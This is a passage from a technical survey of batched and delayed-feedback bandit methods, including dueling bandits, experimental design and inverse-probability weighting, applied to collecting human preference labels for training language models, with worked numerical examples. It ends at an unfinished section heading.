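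Three rounds are enough for asymptotic optimality, which fixes the problem first and then lets $T$ grow, so that any gap eventually becomes easy to detect. The earlier bounds require $\log\log T$ or $\log T$ rounds because they must hold for every gap at a fixed $T$. A labeling project has a fixed budget and unknown gaps, so the earlier bounds are more relevant to it. The size of the first batch in the three-round algorithm also depends on $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is less than four for a million questions, so the theory describes much larger projects.

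### Pairwise comparisons

A dueling bandit is the closer model for preference labels. Agarwal and colleagues studied the batched version under two sets of assumptions in *Batched Dueling Bandits*.

The weaker assumption is the Condorcet condition, which requires that one option, the Condorcet winner, beat every other with a probability of at least 50%. It doesn't restrict how the other options compare with one another. For example, the story might beat three other explanations that beat each other in a circle.

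The stronger assumptions require a consistent ranking. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as either gap between neighbors. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, the gap between $i$ and $k$ is no larger than the sum of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both. In the compound-interest example, both gaps between neighbors are 0.23, and the story's gap over the definition is 0.38, which lies between 0.23 and the sum, 0.46.

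The table gives their results for $K$ options, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. It leaves out constants.

| Assumption | Rounds used by the algorithm | Regret of the algorithm | Least possible worst-case regret with $M$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | $M$ | $K^2\,T^{1/M}\log T/\epsilon$ | $K\,T^{1/M}/(M^2\epsilon)$ |
| Transitivity and triangle inequality | $2M+1$ | $K M\,T^{1/M}\log T/\epsilon$ | $K\,T^{1/M}/(M^2\epsilon)$ |

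The factor $T^{1/M}$ is the same as for ordinary bandits, so extra rounds don't help more when the learner sees only winners instead of payoffs. The two assumptions differ mainly in how regret grows with the number of options. Under the Condorcet condition, the algorithm compares all active pairs and drops any option that clearly loses to another. With 100 options, it starts with 4,950 pairs. If there is a consistent ranking, the learner can instead find a strong option in a small random sample and compare all the others with it. Without a ranking, a strong option that isn't the Condorcet winner may not help much in ruling out weak ones.

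Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, later removed most of this disadvantage. In each round of their algorithm, C2B, the learner picks as its candidate the option that confidently beats the most others. It compares the options that the candidate beats only with the candidate, and compares each remaining option with all active ones. This second rule prevents a good but suboptimal option from staying the candidate forever. For example, if the second-best of five options has beaten the bottom three, and the best has beaten only the second-best, the best must also be compared with the bottom three to become the candidate.

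With about $\log T$ rounds, the part of C2B's regret that grows with $T$ is of order $\log T$ times the sum of $1/\Delta_j$ over the weaker options, where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the winner and option $j$. Fully adaptive algorithms achieve the same rate. The $K^2$ remains only in a part that doesn't grow with $T$, but that part can still be the larger one in a short project with many options.

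Experiments agree with the theory fairly well. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, Agarwal and colleagues ran their ranking-based algorithm for 100,000 comparisons with $M$ set to 2, 8 and 16, which allows up to 5, 17 and 33 rounds. Regret fell as $M$ rose. On simulated Bradley–Terry data with 100 options, regret at the highest setting was almost identical to that of RMED, the best of the fully adaptive algorithms they tested. Agarwal and colleagues also tested C2B on six sets of real preferences, including sushi rankings, Irish election ballots and search results. With $\log T$ rounds, it performed about as well as RUCB, another fully adaptive algorithm, on five of the six. With six more rounds, it beat RUCB on all six and came close to RMED on five.

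### How far the results apply to language models

Read literally, these results suggest that a labeling project with a dozen well-sized rounds loses little compared with one that updates after every answer. But they concern regret, not the quality of the finished model, and their assumptions hold only partly for language models.

The theory's most doubtful assumption is that the options stay the same. A bandit learner with two rounds can commit to the story because the story was available from the start. But a language model that at first writes only formulas may begin to write stories only after several updates, each of which makes slightly more story-like answers likely enough to be compared. The learner then uses rounds to find new options as well as to choose among old ones. The theory accounts only for the choosing, so it probably underestimates the value of additional rounds.

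Counting every possible answer as an option from the beginning would restore the assumption, but there would be far too many options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A bound that grows with $\sqrt{KT}$ is uninformative once $K$ exceeds $T$, because a learner can lose at most one point per question.

Linear bandits avoid this problem because their regret can depend on the number of features instead of the number of options. For an unlimited number of options, the bound of Esfandiari and colleagues grows at least as fast as $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of questions. For a reward model with 4,096 features and a million questions, $d\sqrt{T}$ is about four million, so the bound is still meaningless. If 30 features explained most of what labelers prefer, it would be about 30,000, before logarithmic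 factors and the effect of batching. The bound is therefore informative only if human preferences depend on far fewer features than the reward model uses.

The best answer also depends on the prompt, or context. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies such problems without assuming that payoffs are linear. Batching again causes an unavoidable loss only below about $\log\log T$ rounds. But that loss is measured against a fully adaptive learner, which itself needs an enormous number of questions if the contexts vary in many ways and it can assume little about how they are related.

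Preferences may also change during a project, for example when the developer revises the instructions or hires labelers with different tastes. Esfandiari and colleagues show that if payoffs can change arbitrarily, any learner that asks $T$ questions in $M$ batches can lose an amount of order $T/M$, because payoffs can change just after it commits to a batch. For a million questions in 12 rounds, $T/M$ is about 83,000. With three options, the learner would need at least several hundred rounds to match a fully adaptive one.

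Growing batches are a disadvantage when payoffs change over time. Qiao and Wu prove that regret then depends on the square root of the sum of the squared batch sizes. For a million questions in 12 rounds, this square root is about 289,000 with equal batches and about 577,000 with batches that double each time, because the last batch contains half the questions. Real preferences don't change in the worst way the theory allows, so these figures are far too pessimistic for most projects. Still, a developer who expects preferences to drift has good reason to prefer regular batches of similar size, even though they do badly when preferences are stable.

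The margins for dropping an option assume that errors are independent, so that they average out as labels accumulate. But one labeler's errors often go in the same direction, for instance toward long answers. Even a weak correlation matters in a large batch. If any two judgments by one labeler have a correlation of 0.01, then 1,000 labels from that person are worth only about 91 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about 99. A learner that treats them as independent will be too confident and drop good options. Dividing the 1,000 labels among 40 people who judge independently of one another would make them worth about 800.

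## When only the final model counts

A developer who pays labelers has little reason to care about most of the regret that builds up during a project. If a labeler rejects a muddled explanation of compound interest, no customer has seen it, and the label costs the same as any other. The developer wants the best final model for the labels bought, and a project with that goal can often use fewer rounds.

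### Paid labelers and live users

Whether regret matters depends on who compares the answers. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between companies that learn from their users and companies that pay annotators. Regret is the right measure when users compare answers, as when ChatGPT asks them to choose between two. With paid annotators, the aim is a good model at the lowest labeling cost, and the answers they compare can be bad as long as the labels are useful. The developer can then also choose the prompts, which *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) discusses for projects with separate learning and deployment phases.

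Theorists call the problem without live users "pure exploration" or "best-arm identification". The learner asks $n$ questions and then recommends one option. Its loss, called the simple regret, is how much worse the recommended option is than the best one. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out that bad choices before the last step add nothing to this loss.

One might expect a learner with low regret to make good recommendations too, but *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that the two goals conflict. If $R_n$ is the regret over $n$ questions and $r_n$ is the simple regret at the end, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives the relation as

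$$r_n \ge e^{-C R_n}$$

for some positive constant $C$. A learner with very low regret rarely tries the weaker options, so it has little evidence that they really are weaker. If its regret grows like $\log n$, its simple regret can shrink only like a power of $n$. A learner that tries every option equally often has much higher regret, but its simple regret shrinks exponentially.

A developer can try every option equally often in a single batch, which is probably the sensible plan for a choice among three explanations.

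Developers can be too indifferent to bad answers, though. Liu and colleagues found that always comparing the pair with the most uncertain preference estimate was not the best way to explore, even when they judged only the final model. This is probably because the estimate can be very uncertain for two terrible answers, and a label saying which is worse is of little use to a model that should produce neither.

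### Finding the best of many candidates

With hundreds of candidates, dividing labels evenly wastes many of them on candidates that a few labels would rule out. The Successive Rejects method drops one candidate after each phase and makes nearly the best possible use of a fixed budget, but it needs 999 phases for 1,000 candidates.

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, worked out how few rounds are enough. They treated each of $n$ options as a coin with an unknown chance of heads and looked for the $k$ coins most likely to land heads. For pairwise comparisons, a toss means comparing an option with another picked at random, and heads means the first option wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest score also wins most often against random opponents.

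Like batched successive elimination, their algorithm tries all remaining options equally often and drops the weakest. But it discards a larger fraction in each round than in the one before, because a smaller field leaves more tosses for each survivor. With $r$ rounds, the number of tosses it needs is of order

$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\left(\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}(n)+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the $k$-th best coin and the next, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, and $\mathrm{ilog}^{(r)}$ means taking the logarithm $r$ times, with a minimum of 1. For 1,000 coins, this term is 6.9 with one round and 1.9 with two.

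Suppose the developer wants the single best of 1,000 candidates, the gap is 0.1 and a 5% chance of error is acceptable. With one round, the algorithm's settings require about 2.4 million tosses. With two rounds, the algorithm uses about 1.4 million tosses to cut the field to 146 candidates and another 310,000 to pick the winner, for a total saving of 28%. A third round would raise the total to about 2.2 million, because the algorithm would then keep more than half of the candidates after the first round. These settings come from a worst-case proof, so a real project could probably use far fewer tosses, but the saving from extra rounds is modest in any case.

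For very large $n$, the algorithm reaches the best possible order of growth in about $\log^* n$ rounds, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get down to 1. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that about this many rounds are necessary. Since $\log^* n$ grows extremely slowly, they conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic number of options. Earlier methods halved the number of options each round, so they needed 16 rounds for 65,536 options. The number of rounds here doesn't depend on the number of questions, whereas for regret it grows at least like $\log\log T$.

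The saving in labels can be much larger when the gaps are uneven. Suppose the runner-up among 100 candidates is 0.1 behind the best, and the other 98 are 0.5 behind. The number of labels needed to tell a candidate from the best is proportional to one over the squared gap, which is 100 for the runner-up and 4 for each of the others. With a single batch, the developer doesn't know which candidate is the runner-up, so has to collect 100 labels for each one, or 10,000 in total. With two batches, the developer can collect 4 labels for each candidate and then 100 for each of the two finalists, or 600 in total. However, the developer has to guess the right size for the first batch. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether a method that adjusts to unknown gaps must use more rounds when the gaps are small.

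### Planning comparisons before the answers arrive

When answers share features, as in a linear bandit, the developer has to choose comparisons that reveal how much each feature matters. Statisticians call this experimental design, and in the simplest case the developer can choose every comparison before collecting any labels.

Suppose labelers rate how much better one answer is than another on a numerical scale. The expected rating is a weighted sum of the differences between the answers in $d$ features, and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every pair. If $x_i$ is the list of feature differences in pair $i$, the information about the weights is

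$$V = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

Because the ratings don't appear in this formula, the developer can calculate in advance how precise the estimates will be for any set of questions and choose the best set. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $V$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

For example, explanations might differ in whether they include a story and whether they include a worked sum. With a noise variance of 1, the determinant is 2,500 if 50 pairs differ only in the story and 50 only in the sum. It is 10,000 if all 100 pairs differ in both, with the story and the sum in the same explanation in half the pairs and in different explanations in the other half. The second design makes the region of plausible weights half as large with the same number of labels, because every label gives information about both features.

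Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design also minimizes the largest uncertainty over all candidate questions, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025). With a single batch of $n$ labels, the variance of the predicted rating is at most about $\sigma^2 d/n$ for every pair. Later rounds could still help the developer concentrate on the best answers, but this guarantee holds without them.

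Preference labels record only which answer won, and this makes the information depend on the unknown scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the first answer wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a win-or-lose result. It is highest for an even match and falls toward zero when the winner is obvious.

| Chance that the better answer wins | Score difference | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Labels worth as much as 100 on even pairs |
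|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A label on a pair with a 95% favorite therefore carries about a fifth as much weight as a label on an even pair. But the two answers must still differ. If only one feature matters and the developer can make it differ by any amount, the most informative pair is one that the better answer wins 92% of the time. The difference needed to reach 92% depends on the feature's weight, which the developer is trying to find out.

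The guarantees reflect this problem. The number of comparisons in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound for the final policy grows in proportion to $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. $\kappa$ is 4 if every pair is evenly matched, about 21 if the most lopsided pair has a 95% favorite, and about 101 if it has a 99% favorite.

### What a small first batch buys

A developer can remove most of this uncertainty by using a few labels to find out which pairs have a strong favorite. Suppose the developer can collect 5,000 labels. In half of the available pairs, annotators are equally likely to prefer either response, and in the other half they prefer one response 95% of the time, but the developer can't tell which pairs are which. If the pairs are otherwise equally informative, 5,000 chosen at random have a total weight of about 744.

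Now suppose the developer sends 500 random pairs first and fits a reward model to the results. If this model can pick out the even pairs, the remaining 4,500 labels add 1,125 to the first batch's 74, for a total of 1,199. Reaching that total with random pairs would take about 8,100 labels. If one in five of the pairs the model picks is lopsided, the total is still 1,017, or 37% more than 5,000 random pairs would give. Knowing the even pairs from the beginning would give 1,250, so after a good first batch, further rounds can add only about 4%.

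Rough predictions are good enough because the weight changes little when the probability is near 50%. A pair that the developer thinks is even but that really has a 70% favorite still has a weight of 0.21, or 84% of the maximum. The first batch must still be large enough to train a usable reward model. Five hundred labels might be enough if 30 features explain most preferences, but probably not if explaining them takes thousands of features. The calculation also assumes that the second batch isn't full of near-duplicates.

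It also matters which answer the learner compares against. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyze a learner that always compares an answer from its current policy with one from the starting model. In their example, the starting model nearly always gives an answer that scores 0, while two rare answers score much higher, say 10 and 8. Both beat the usual answer more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons give almost no information about which of the two is better. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and the comparison has over 300 times the weight of either comparison with the usual answer.

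Li and Yan prove that such a learner can remain measurably worse than the best policy for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the highest score. With a highest score of 10 and good answers that are rare enough, the learner has at least a 1 in 64 chance of staying stuck for about 11,000 comparisons. They address this by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous version, so that both sides of the comparison improve. A project with only one batch can't do this because it has no newer version to draw on.

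### Collecting pairs until they are worth asking about

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues turned experimental design into an algorithm that alternates between collecting pairs and sending them to labelers. They study a program that controls a simulated machine, and a labeler compares two recorded attempts at a task. The score of an attempt is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm works as follows:

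1. Draw a random set of weights that is plausible given the labels so far, and train a policy to do well under it.
2. Record an attempt by this policy and one by a comparison policy, and add the pair to a pool without asking for a label.
3. Repeat until the determinant of the information matrix, counting the unlabeled pairs, has grown by a factor of $1+C$.
4. Select pairs from the pool one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most. Stop when the selection has as large a determinant as the whole pool, or after about as many labels as the pool has pairs.
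5. Send the selected pairs to labelers all at once, then update the estimated weights.

The information matrix leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, so the learner can compute when a batch is ready before collecting any labels. Step 4 may select the same informative pair more than once and skip others.

They prove that for $T$ pairs of attempts, the number of batches is at most of order $d\log T$. Compared with their version that collects a label after every pair, the bound on regret grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+C}$, or 1.4 when $C$ is 1. But the number of batches is much larger than in the bandit examples. With 30 features of suitable scale and a million pairs, the bound allows about 450 batches. One reason is that the determinant multiplies the information in all 30 directions, so it doubles when each direction gains 2.3%.

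In experiments on balancing a pole on a moving cart, a formula supplied the preferences instead of human labelers. Each method had a limit of 150 questions. Over ten runs, the versions with and without batches did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which looked up the true reward about 4.9 million times. The version with batches and experimental design performed best and needed far fewer labels than the others.

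Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also tested versions of each algorithm that only explore. These performed badly throughout training, while they collected labels, so their regret was large, but their final policies were again competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. The task, balancing a pole, was easy, and the simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumed. The researchers don't know whether one algorithm could guarantee both low regret and a good final policy.

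### When each round makes the next one possible

A few rounds are not enough, however large the batches are, in some reinforcement learning problems where an action affects which situations the learner meets later.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, count how many times a learner must deploy a new policy to find a nearly optimal one. The learner can collect a large batch of attempts from each deployment, but each attempt has $H$ steps, and the learner sees a late step only if the earlier ones go well. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages, where patients may drop out if the first stage doesn't work, leaving too little data to plan the next.

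They prove that with $N$ attempts per deployment and $d$ features, a learner may need on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\log_d(NH)}$$

deployments. For 100 steps, 10 features and a million attempts per deployment, this is about 13, ignoring constants. Increasing the batches to a billion attempts reduces it only to about 9. If the learner must use a single policy without any randomness in each deployment, the number is of order $dH$.

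This setting still needs fewer rounds when only the final policy matters. For problems with few states and actions, Yin and colleagues describe a method that explores well enough in $2H$ rounds to find a good policy for any reward. A related low-regret method has an additional factor of $\log\log T$ in its number of rounds.

*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) shows that the number of rounds needed can also depend on the number of features, $d$. The learner in the paper can ask about any action in any situation, and it receives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. Even so, some problems require at least on the order of $\log\log d$ rounds unless the number of questions grows faster than any power of $d$.

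The problem is hard because the value of a situation depends on the values of the situations that follow it. In the proof's construction, the later situations cancel out what the learner's questions would have revealed about many combinations of features. After each round, the learner can see which combinations are still hidden and ask about them next, but part of the new information cancels out too. The proof guarantees that at least $d^{1/4}$ dimensions stay hidden after one round and $d^{1/16}$ after two. For $d = 65{,}536$, these bounds would be 16 and 2, although the theorem applies only when $d$ is sufficiently large.

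Preference training on single answers is closer to a bandit problem than to either of these. Each token is added to the text before it, so there are no unknown consequences to discover, and a developer can show a labeler any complete answer directly. The lower bound of Johnson and colleagues also requires an infinite set of actions and no fixed end, while a language model has a finite vocabulary and a length limit. In theory, a small first batch and one or two larger ones could be enough.

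In practice, the policy usually writes the answers being compared, and it may need several updates, each building on the last, to reach new kinds of answers. Suppose the starting model uses an analogy in one explanation out of 1,000 and develops one analogy in 1,000 into a full story. A batch of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 answers, of which about 20 have an analogy and probably none is a story. If labelers like the analogies and the update leads the model to use one in nearly every answer, the next 10,000 comparisons will contain about 20 stories. Getting 20 stories from the starting model would take about 10 million comparisons.

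A developer who already knows that stories work well can write some by hand and skip that round. This is harder for models that act over many steps, such as coding agents, because a labeler can judge how a model handles the fortieth step only if the model reaches that step.

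## Judgments that arrive late or never

In real labeling operations, some answers arrive days after the others and a few never arrive. Developers then have to choose new questions and fit models with gaps in the data, whereas the discussion so far has assumed complete batches. How much the gaps matter depends mainly on whether preferences stay stable during the wait and whether the missing labels differ from the rest.

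### What a delay costs

In a delayed-feedback bandit, the learner asks a question at every step but sees the answer only some steps later. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret if payoffs are random but stable, and multiplies their bound on the regret if an opponent may choose the payoffs.

With stable payoffs, a late answer is as useful as a fresh one, and any answer about an option can stand in for any other answer about it. Joulani and colleagues use this to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for immediate answers:

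1. The algorithm names the option it wants to try.
2. If an unused answer about that option is waiting in a queue, the learner passes it to the algorithm, which names its next option. This takes no new question.
3. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps asking about that option until an answer about it arrives.
4. Surplus answers go into the queue for their option.

The algorithm inside never experiences a delay, so its usual guarantee holds. The learner asks about option $i$ more often than the algorithm requires, but the excess is at most $G_i$, the largest number of answers about option $i$ that are missing at any time. With $\Delta_i$ as the gap between option $i$ and the best one, the expected regret is at most

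$$R_{\text{no delay}} + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

A simpler method uses no queues and applies UCB1, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, to whatever answers have arrived. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million questions, the guarantee without delay is about 1,100, and a constant delay of 10,000 questions adds at most 1,000. With 100 million questions, the guarantee without delay rises to about 1,500, but the delay still adds at most 1,000. Random delays that average 10,000 questions are hardly worse, because the expected maximum number of missing answers over a million questions is at most about 10,800.

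An opponent can change the payoffs between two questions, so one answer can no longer stand in for another. Joulani and colleagues therefore run several copies of the algorithm. A copy that has asked a question waits for its answer, and a free copy asks the next one. If at most $G$ answers are missing at any time, $G+1$ copies are enough, but each learns from only about $T/(G+1)$ of the $T$ questions. If a copy's regret after $n$ questions is at most $\sqrt{n}$, the total is at most

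$$(G+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{G+1}} = \sqrt{(G+1)\,T}.$$

For a million questions and a delay of 10,000, that is about 100,000, or 100 times the regret without delay. Joulani and colleagues had no proof that bandit learners must incur this much regret. The matching lower bounds they knew of were for learners that see the payoffs of all options after every step. Labelers don't choose their answers to work against the learner, so the additive result is probably the better guide for a labeling project unless the developer changes the instructions midway.

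Sending questions in batches of $b$ is a form of delay in which at most $b-1$ answers are missing at a time. With two options and a gap of 0.1, batches of 5,000 therefore add at most about 500 to the regret. This bound is realistic for equal batches, because the learner chooses the whole first batch blindly, but it is far too pessimistic for growing batches. The five-round schedule for a million questions includes a batch of about 377,000, but with a gap of 0.1 the learner almost certainly drops the weaker option before sending it. The missing answers then add no regret, although the bound allows nearly 38,000.

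### Mistaking silence for a preference

Delay is more harmful when the learner can't tell a missing answer from a negative one. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who is looking at product A when the site suggests product B. Until the shopper clicks on B, the data look like a preference for A. In the paper's model, every pending comparison looks like a win for the second option.

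They correct for this using the distribution of delays, which the learner must know. Suppose 40% of answers arrive within 50 steps, and the learner made 100 comparisons 50 steps ago. If the first option wins 70% of the time, about 28 of its wins have arrived. The learner divides 28 by the 40 answers expected so far, instead of by all 100 comparisons, and gets 70%.

Yi and colleagues tested the correction on six datasets, including tennis results and preferences for sushi and cars, with 200,000 comparisons and an average delay of 100. Without the correction, RUCB, a standard dueling algorithm, failed to converge on any of them. With it, RUCB had the lowest regret of the three corrected methods on five of the six. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results because it contains the factor $1/\tau_1^2$, where $\tau_1$ is the chance that an answer arrives within one step. In the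 experiments $\tau_1$ was 1%, so the factor was 10,000. Another of their algorithms requires only the average delay as input, and the delay is again an additive term in its bound.

When a live user hasn't responded, the collector often can't tell whether the judgment is late or will never arrive. Yi and colleagues cite data from the advertising company Criteo, where only 35% of responses arrived within an hour and 13% took more than two weeks. Paid labeling mostly avoids this problem, since a vendor can report which questions are still open.

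### A waiting window and weighted labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, study a learner that stops waiting for a label after $M$ further questions. A label arrives within this window with probability $\rho$, which the learner knows. Labels that have arrived in time get the weight $w = 1/\rho$, and all others get $w = 0$. This is called inverse-probability weighting. If $s$ is the score difference between the two answers and $y$ is 1 when the first one wins and 0 otherwise, the loss for one comparison is

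$$-\big[\,w y \log \sigma(s) + (1 - w y)\log \sigma(-s)\,\big].$$

$wy$ is zero both when a label is missing and when the first answer loses. The extra weight on the wins that arrive is meant to compensate for the missing ones. Suppose the first answer wins 70% of 1,000 comparisons and 80% of the labels arrive, whatever the outcome. The learner then has 560 wins, 240 losses and 200 missing labels.

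| Treatment of missing labels | Calculation | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 560 / 800 | 70% |
| Count them as defeats | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Count them as defeats and weight wins by 1/0.8 | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring delays biases the estimate. In this example, the bias comes only from counting missing labels as defeats. If arrival doesn't depend on the outcome, the labels that arrive are a fair sample, and the learner can drop the others. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2022) does this and proves that the resulting confidence regions are valid, including for the logistic model that underlies Bradley–Terry. Dropping is also more precise here, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, against 2.0 with weighting. The weighted estimate would need almost 50% more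 comparisons to match that precision.

In experiments, however, Wang and colleagues' method had lower regret than a version that dropped missing labels and one that filled them in with the model's own predictions. The experiments used simulated problems with 20 options and 20 features, and 29 tasks in which the learner looked for the best of 500 prompts for a language model. A prompt's payoff was its accuracy on 50 test examples. In the simulated problems, delays were random and unrelated to the outcome, so bias from dropping labels can't explain the method's advantage there. One possible explanation is that the learner always puts its current favorite first, so each pending comparison counts as a defeat for the favorite and may push the learner to try other options while it waits.

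### Does the window really multiply regret?

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of

$$\frac{M}{\rho}\,d\sqrt{T},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If $M$ really multiplied regret, doubling the window would be as bad as doubling the number of features. But the factor comes from the method and its proof.

The weight $1/\rho$ is correct only for questions whose window has closed. Judgments on newer questions have had less time to arrive, so the loss counts too many of these questions as defeats. At most $M$ questions have open windows at any time. The proof assumes that each can distort the estimate as much as a single label could before any other data exist, although one wrongly counted comparison matters far less after 100,000 labels.

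*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar window but accounts for this shrinking influence. Its regret bound is of order $(d\sqrt{T} + Md)/\rho$, so the window adds a term to the bound instead of multiplying it. The same argument should work for pairwise comparisons if the learner also reduces its exploration bonus, which in Wang and colleagues' algorithm grows with $M$.

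Other work supports this. Howson and colleagues obtain an additive delay term for a learner that drops missing labels. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves an additive bound for pairwise comparisons, even when an adversary can flip some of the labels. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) removes the number of features from the delay term for a fixed list of options with numerical payoffs. The table compares the bounds for a million questions, 20 features, a window of 1,000 and an average delay of $\mu = 100$, assuming that nearly all labels arrive in time and nobody tampers with them.

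| Result | What the learner observes | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Winner of a pair | $Md\sqrt{T}$ | 20,000,000 |
| Vernade and colleagues | Success or failure of one option | $d\sqrt{T} + Md$ | 40,000 |
| Howson and colleagues | Payoff of one option, including yes or no | $d\sqrt{T} + d^{3/2}\mu$ | 29,000 |
| Oh | Winner of a pair | $d\sqrt{T} + d\mu$ | 22,000 |
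| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Payoff of one option | $\sqrt{dT} + \mu$ | 4,600 |

The settings differ, so the comparison is only rough. But 20 million is more than the learner could lose even by choosing the worst pair every time.

The factor $1/\rho$ may also be too large. Both Vernade and colleagues and Yi and colleagues prove lower bounds that grow only like $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. If a quarter of the labels arrive, that is a factor of 2 instead of 4. A longer window raises $\rho$. Vernade and colleagues suggest twice the average delay as a natural window length, since at least half of all answers must then arrive in time.

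### When hard comparisons come back last

All these corrections assume that the delay is unrelated to the comparison. Yi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may hesitate longer over nearly even pairs. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a psychological model in which evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a pair whose favorite is chosen 95% of the time takes on average 39% less time to decide than an even pair. For labelers, the difference may be only seconds or minutes, but it can grow to days if they are allowed to skip hard pairs or if a vendor sends those pairs to a second labeler.

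Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts. The new model is clearly better on half of them, where it wins 90% of the time, and the two are even on the other half, so the new model's true win rate is 70%. After a week, judgments have come back for 90% of the clear pairs but only 30% of the even ones.

| Pairs | Sent | Returned | Wins for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
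| Clear | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Even | 500 | 150 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 480 |

The new model wins 80% of the returned labels. Correcting with a constant $\rho$ doesn't change this, because dividing the 480 wins by 0.6, the fraction of labels that arrived, gives 800 out of 1,000, which is still 80%. Weighting clear pairs by 1/0.9 and even pairs by 1/0.3 gives the right total of 450 + 250 = 700 wins. But the developer would have to know how likely a label is to return for each kind of pair, and weighting can't correct for a kind whose labels never return.

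A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of pairs avoids the bias, because the returned labels are still a fair sample within each kind. But it has little evidence about the even pairs, where labels are most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each label's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the 600 returned labels contain only 46% of the information in all 1,000. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds would estimate a single score difference of 1.39 for all pairs, compared with 0.85 from the complete labels.

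Even a perfect reward model goes wrong if the delay depends on the judgment itself. Suppose labelers have to write an explanation whenever they prefer the old model, and they finish 60% of those judgments in time but 90% of the others. If the two models are evenly matched, the new one will still be preferred in 60% of the judgments that arrive in time.

Schlisselberg and colleagues propose a method that works whatever the reason for the delay. The learner chooses its sample before any answers arrive and waits until nearly all of them are in. It then estimates each option's payoff twice, filling in the missing answers first as favorably and then as unfavorably as possible. It drops an option only if its favorable estimate is clearly worse than another option's unfavorable one. When options share features, filling in a missing answer can raise one option's estimate and lower another's, so the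 learner has to fill in the gaps separately for each option.

In the example, the new model's win rate after a week could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, so the developer can't yet conclude it is better. Once 950 labels are back, including all the clear pairs, the range is about 67.5% to 72.5%, not counting sampling error. The developer has to wait longer for this narrower range. For linear bandits, the delay term grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 4.5 with 20 features, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. A developer with a steady stream of labels can get much of the benefit by leaving out all questions from the last two weeks, including those that labelers have already answered.

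Slow answers can also be useful, because hesitation suggests a weak preference. In simulations based on three real datasets, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that a learner using decision times as well as choices made fewer mistakes in finding the best option. The times helped most for strong preferences, where choices alone reveal little. But this method needs the time a labeler spent on the decision, and a vendor's turnaround time is a poor substitute because it consists mostly of waiting.

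### Choosing questions while answers are pending

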